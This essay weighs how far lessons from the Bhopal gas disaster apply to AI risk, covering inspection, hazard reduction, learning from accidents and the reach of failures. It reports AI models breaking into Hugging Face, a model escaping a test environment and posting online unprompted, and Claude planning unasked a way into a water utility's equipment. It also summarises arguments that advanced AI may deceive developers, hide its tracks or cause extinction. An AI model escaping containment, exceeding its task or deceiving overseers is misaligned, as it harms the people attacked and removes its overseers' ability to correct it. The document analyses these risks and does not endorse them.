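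The suit is some evidence that a developer's home government will not ignore harm to outsiders. California is suing one of its best-known AI companies even though it has a large AI industry to protect. But it sued four months after the break-in, and the remedies Xinhua lists do not include damages for Hugging Face.

Foreigners harmed by a Californian AI company might also have a better chance in American courts than the people of Bhopal did. Judge Keenan dismissed the Bhopal claims largely because the evidence was in India, whereas after an AI failure the most important records and witnesses would often be at the developer's offices. But the victims would first have to find out which company was responsible, which took Hugging Face nine days even with its own security investigators.

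## Which lessons from chemical plants depend on distance?

An argument from analogy infers that two things alike in some ways are also alike in another. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the sun and turn on their axes, as the Earth does, and concluded that they might have living creatures too. Textbooks advise that similarities strengthen such an argument and differences weaken it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that many of both have no bearing on the conclusion. For example, a planet could have life without a moon, but probably not without water. The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore held that an analogy fails if the feature that causes the result in the first case is known to be missing from the second.

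The short reach of toxic gas weakens the case for applying a lesson from chemical plants to AI only if the lesson depends on that short reach. One way to check is to imagine a plant storing a gas that never thins as it spreads, and ask whether the lesson would still hold there.

### Catastrophe before wide adoption

This lesson depends on the hazard being present before customers buy anything, not on distance. A plant full of such a gas would be dangerous however little pesticide it sold. When the gas leaked at Bhopal, India's Central Insecticides Board was planning to withdraw approval for Sevin, according to Ayres and Rohatgi. Its reasons concerned the dangers of using the insecticide rather than making it, and a regulator who considered only use would have missed the danger of the gas stored at the plant.

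The lesson requires a route from the site to the victims. Air always provides one for a gas, but an isolated AI system may have none. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was a research model with no customers. The break-in is evidence that a model can cause harm before it is adopted, although the harm fell far short of a catastrophe.

### Inspecting a few sites

Inspection depends on how many sites hold the hazard, not on how far it can travel. In 1984 Madhya Pradesh had 15 inspectors for 8,000 factories, and only two were based in Bhopal. Ayres and Rohatgi report that each had to visit more than 400 plants a year by public transport, in about 200 working days. The inspectors regarded the Union Carbide plant as a model of safety because only one fatal accident had occurred there in recent years.

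Training a frontier model takes so many specialised chips that only a few sites can do it, which should make inspection easier. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep track of the most advanced chips through shipment and inventory records and through features in the chips that report their location. But *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes two limits on treating chips like uranium. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and the release of a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear equivalent.

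Inspection therefore fails because of copying rather than distance. An inspector with a list of training sites will miss a copied model next door as easily as one on another continent. The lesson about inspection still holds for training and for models whose weights stay with the developer.

### Reducing the hazard at its source

If gas did not thin as it spread, buffer zones would be useless, and storing less gas would be one of the few protections left. The case for reducing a hazard at its source is therefore stronger when distance offers no protection.

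Bhopal also shows why catching a hazard after it escapes is a poor safeguard. Ayres and Rohatgi put the maximum capacity of the plant's scrubber at about 8 tonnes of methyl isocyanate an hour, but they also give a rated capacity of only 86 kilograms an hour. If 40 tonnes escaped in 90 minutes, the rate was about 27 tonnes an hour. Even at the higher capacity, a working scrubber would have caught less than a third of the gas. Ayres and Rohatgi conclude that the tanks should have been smaller or the scrubber much larger, and that storage in drums would have been safer still.

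Reducing a hazard is harder when the dangerous thing is also the useful thing. Union Carbide's customers wanted insecticide and had no use for MIC, but an AI model that finds security weaknesses for a defender can also find them for an attacker. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face could not use leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself in July, because the American government had made the companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities before release, so it used Chinese models instead. Chemical companies face trade-offs too. One way of making this type of insecticide avoids MIC but requires storing phosgene, a gas that armies used as a weapon in the First World War.

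### A ceiling on the toll

The idea that one accident can kill only so many people depends heavily on distance. The amount of methyl isocyanate (MIC) in the tank did not limit the toll at Bhopal. In American tests, rats and mice began to die at a concentration of 20 parts per million. A resting adult, who breathes roughly half a cubic metre of air an hour, would inhale about 47 milligrams of MIC in two hours at that concentration. The tank held forty tonnes, more than 800 million times that amount.

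This comparison is crude because people may respond to the gas differently from rats, but even if it were off by a factor of a hundred, there would still have been enough poison to kill several times the population of Bhopal. People inhaled almost none of the gas. It killed thousands rather than millions because it thinned as it spread and a limited number of people lived within a few kilometres.

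Files and commands are not used up in this way. An AI failure has other limits, such as the number of connected systems with the same weakness and what those systems control. These limits may be strict. The CrowdStrike update, for example, spread around the world but affected less than 1% of Windows computers. But the limits on an AI failure are unknown, and nobody can work them out from a map and a stock list, as a company can for the worst-case release from a chemical tank.

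Companies can misjudge the maximum loss even from a chemical plant. Ayres and Rohatgi report that Union Carbide may have declined a chance in 1984 to raise its liability insurance from $200 million to $300 million for an extra $36,000 a year. It later settled the Bhopal claims for $470 million.

### Learning from accidents

*The Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (2024), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, uses the disaster forty years later to explain how to avoid hazards that make runaway reactions more likely. Nearly every other producer of MIC had stopped storing it in bulk within ten years of the leak. They could learn from the accident because it had left them, their regulators and most of India unharmed. If the gas had not thinned as it spread, far fewer people might have survived to learn from it.

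Learning therefore depends on distance indirectly. People must survive and notice an accident to learn from it, and distance is one reason they survive, but not the only one. The CrowdStrike failure reached every continent where people used the product, yet its victims were back at work within days. A long reach prevents learning only when the harm is also extreme and permanent.

People don't always learn from accidents they survive and notice, either. The Bhopal plant had at least six serious accidents before December 1984, one of them fatal. In 1982 three visiting experts from the parent company found that valves were leaking and that workers were cleaning filters without first inserting slip blinds, metal plates that seal off a section of pipe. On the night of the disaster, workers washed out pipes without inserting one, and Ayres and Rohatgi think this is probably how water reached the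 tank. The plant's manager later said he had made all the recommended improvements. A local journalist, R. K. Keswani, had come close to predicting the disaster in print.

Ayres and Rohatgi conclude that people learn caution mainly from accidents they have experienced or seen. People therefore learn it best from small and medium-sized accidents that happen fairly often. When a complex system has never failed badly, its operators may think it can't and become careless.

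#### The argument that there is no second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in *AGI Ruin* that people will have to make the most dangerous AI systems safe without this kind of help:

1. Above some level of ability, an AI system with the wrong goals could kill everyone.
2. Developers can learn from failures only below that level.
3. Some problems may first appear above it. A system may start deceiving its developers, for instance, only once it is capable enough to do so.
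4. The first system above that level therefore has to be safe at the first attempt.

A calculation shows how much the fourth step matters. Suppose that 20 projects each have a 5% chance of a serious accident. An ordinary industry should expect about one accident, and can learn from it to make the remaining projects safer. If any accident would kill everyone, the chance of surviving all 20 projects is about 36%.

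Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepts in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that the critical attempt has to succeed, but he rejects the idea that earlier failures teach little about it. He expects AI abilities to grow gradually, so a system able to overpower humanity would come after slightly less capable ones. Researchers can also study deception in weaker systems before it becomes deadly. But he warns that companies can probably build valuable products without solving the problem, so they may not be forced to learn in time.

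A later exchange narrowed the disagreement. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* discusses Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, which compares AI progress to climbing a ladder in the dark when the top rung will explode and kill everyone. The essay argues that experience with AI so far does not suggest a single such threshold. One reply was that even gradual progress has to cross from failures people can learn from to one that kills the observer. A commenter on the essay answered that conditions before and after that crossing might be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

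This is Hesse's question applied to weaker and stronger AI systems. Christiano has the stronger argument about timing, because the break-ins of 2026 were small failures that came before any large one. But we can't tell from them whether a fix that works on the models involved would work on a far more capable one.

#### Failures that nobody notices

Many of the small failures taught people little at the time. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, lists several that came before the Hugging Face break-in:

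- In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations.
- Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records.
- In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed, deep in a 244-page document, that Claude Mythos Preview had escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages without instruction.

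The Hugging Face incident made front pages and was soon forgotten, and the other incidents drew far less attention. The essay suggests it stood out partly because it made a good story and partly because the AI companies stressed its importance. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, called it the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and executed. Yet on 1 July the security company Sysdig had already described an automated ransomware attacker that apparently needed no human help at any stage, and few people outside the security industry heard of it.

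Some failures stay hidden even from the people running the system. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil engineer compares a flat tyre, which a driver notices at once, with a flat spare, discovered only in an emergency. He worries that AI developers may turn the first kind of failure into the second. If they train a model to pass tests for deception, it may become honest or better at deceiving them.

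A gas leak that burns people's eyes is hard to hide, but an AI agent might conceal a break-in. *The Hugging Face Incident* asks whether a smarter model would have tried to cover its tracks. This isn't known yet, but if more capable models hide their failures better, the accidents we could learn the most from would be especially hard to find.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from an accident. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype about rogue AI steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. Nuclear power may offer a precedent. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted but released little radiation. Pike (2025), in *What will be AI's Challenger disaster*, writes that no new American nuclear plant then received permission to begin construction until 2012, which he attributes to public backlash. High building costs also discouraged new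 plants.

Even the right lesson takes time to apply. According to FAI, the emergency team that followed the Morris worm was announced five weeks later and began with four part-time workers, some with no background in security. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that AI may change the world too quickly for slow trial and error.

### Gas injures on contact, but software needs something to act on

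Yudkowsky's argument requires some way for a computer to kill people, and on this point the comparison with Bhopal may exaggerate the danger of AI. MIC injures whoever breathes it, whereas an AI model's output has no effect until a person or machine acts on it. Arnold and Toner (2021) write in *AI Accidents* that failures of AI tools could cripple the systems that use them, such as power plants and hospitals. The owners of those systems can protect them without making the model any safer.

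Even the scenario in *AGI Ruin* depends on other people. An AI system emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then persuades or bribes someone to mix the proteins into the first stage of a microscopic factory. The companies or that person could refuse. But Yudkowsky presents this scenario as a minimum and thinks a sufficiently capable system would have better methods. Defenders can block the routes they know about, but much of the disagreement about extinction is over how many others exist, which is a matter of judgment.

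AI agents that act directly weaken this defence without removing it. They don't need a human accomplice, but they still need a machine that carries out their commands. During the attacks in Mexico, someone used Claude to break into a large city's water utility. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, the security company Dragos found that Claude, without being asked, identified the systems that run the utility's physical equipment and planned a way into them. The attempt on that equipment failed, but if it had succeeded, the harm would have depended on what remote commands could make the pumps and valves do.

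The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to at least six patients between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. An earlier model had some of the same software faults, but it also had separate hardware that cut off the beam. The manufacturer left this hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software instead. The Therac-25 did not use AI, but the harm an AI system could do by controlling such a machine would also depend mainly on whether separate hardware could cut off the beam.

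People can also defend themselves against gas. Ayres and Rohatgi estimate that a van with a loudspeaker, telling people to breathe through wet cloths, would have saved hundreds or thousands of lives at Bhopal. But the van would have had to reach sleeping families within minutes. A water company, by contrast, can install a pressure valve years before an attack, and one valve may protect thousands of customers. Everyone knows that a gas attacks the lungs, though, while an AI agent can search for systems that their owners forgot to protect. The difference in how harm is done is therefore a good reason to expect most AI failures to be less severe than Bhopal, but it doesn't shorten their reach.

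### Would another analogy fit better?

Some physical accidents reach much farther than a chemical leak. The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and a fire that burned for about ten days carried radioactive material high into the air. Two days after the explosion, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant some 1,100 kilometres away detected the fallout, before the Soviet government had announced the accident. Rain brought down far more fallout in some places than in others. More than 200,000 square kilometres of Europe received significant amounts of caesium-137, although the reactor released less than 30 kilograms of it. Caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years, so about 40% of the caesium released still remains.

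Chernobyl still did the most harm near the reactor. Radiation sickness killed 28 plant workers and firefighters within months. Thousands of people who were children in Belarus, Ukraine and Russia at the time later developed thyroid cancer, many after drinking contaminated milk, but most survived. In Sweden and Britain, the main effects were restrictions on food and farming. Chernobyl's contamination spread much farther than Bhopal's and was harder to clean up, but the accident killed far fewer people in its first weeks.

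| Comparison | What limits its reach | Does the hazard copy itself? | Can anyone recall it? | How it injures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant | Dilution | No | No | Directly, when people breathe or touch it |
| Nuclear reactor | Dilution, rain and radioactive decay | No | No, though people can remove soil and avoid food | Directly, through radiation |
| Pathogen laboratory | Immunity, quarantine and how easily the disease spreads | Often | No, but quarantine or vaccines may end an outbreak | Directly, through infection |
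| Computer worm | The number of connected machines with the right weakness | Yes | No, owners have to clean their own machines | Through the systems it disrupts |
| Defective product | The number sold | No | Often, if buyers can be found | Usually directly, when someone uses it |
| Frontier AI | Connections, weak defences and available chips | People copy it easily; no public case of a model escaping by copying itself | Only copies the developer controls | Through a machine or person that acts on its output |

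Pathogens are the closest physical match for something that can be copied, but they do not always spread far. In 2004 the SARS virus escaped from a laboratory in Beijing. Nine people fell ill and one died before quarantine stopped the outbreak. Some pathogens, such as anthrax, barely spread between people. When anthrax leaked from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, at least 66 people died, mostly within a few kilometres downwind, much as in a toxic gas leak.

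An AI failure spreads more like a computer worm than a chemical release. But a worm cannot change its plan, so the comparison is little help in predicting what an agent might do once it reaches a new system. The GPT-4o update was more like a defective product, because it reached people through their use of ChatGPT. That comparison does not fit the attack on Hugging Face, which had not bought the models that attacked it.

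Product law offers a useful way to think about people who rely on AI. In 1932 Britain's highest court held a manufacturer responsible for a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it, partly because the woman who fell ill from drinking it had no chance to inspect the contents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with the case of a worker injured by a crane he already knew was defective, where the court did not apply the same principle. A patient whose hospital uses a faulty AI program resembles the woman, while a company that follows a chatbot's advice after spotting its mistakes is more like the crane worker.

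Critics of the nuclear comparison point out that AI has many ordinary uses, is hard to detect, develops quickly and belongs largely to private companies. In her 2025 review of 43 works, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close match. It can supply concepts, warn of policies that failed or make bold proposals easier to discuss. Even finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is informative. The same defence applies to Bhopal, since asking why a buffer zone fails against software draws attention to how software is connected and copied. This defence justifies using an analogy to find ideas, but not to estimate how likely a disaster is.

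The claim that a catastrophe can precede wide adoption does not depend on Bhopal alone, and it is stronger with several analogies behind it. A virus can escape from a laboratory before anyone has sold a vaccine, and the Morris worm was a student's experiment with no customers. These hazards spread in quite different ways, but neither needs a commercial market to be dangerous.
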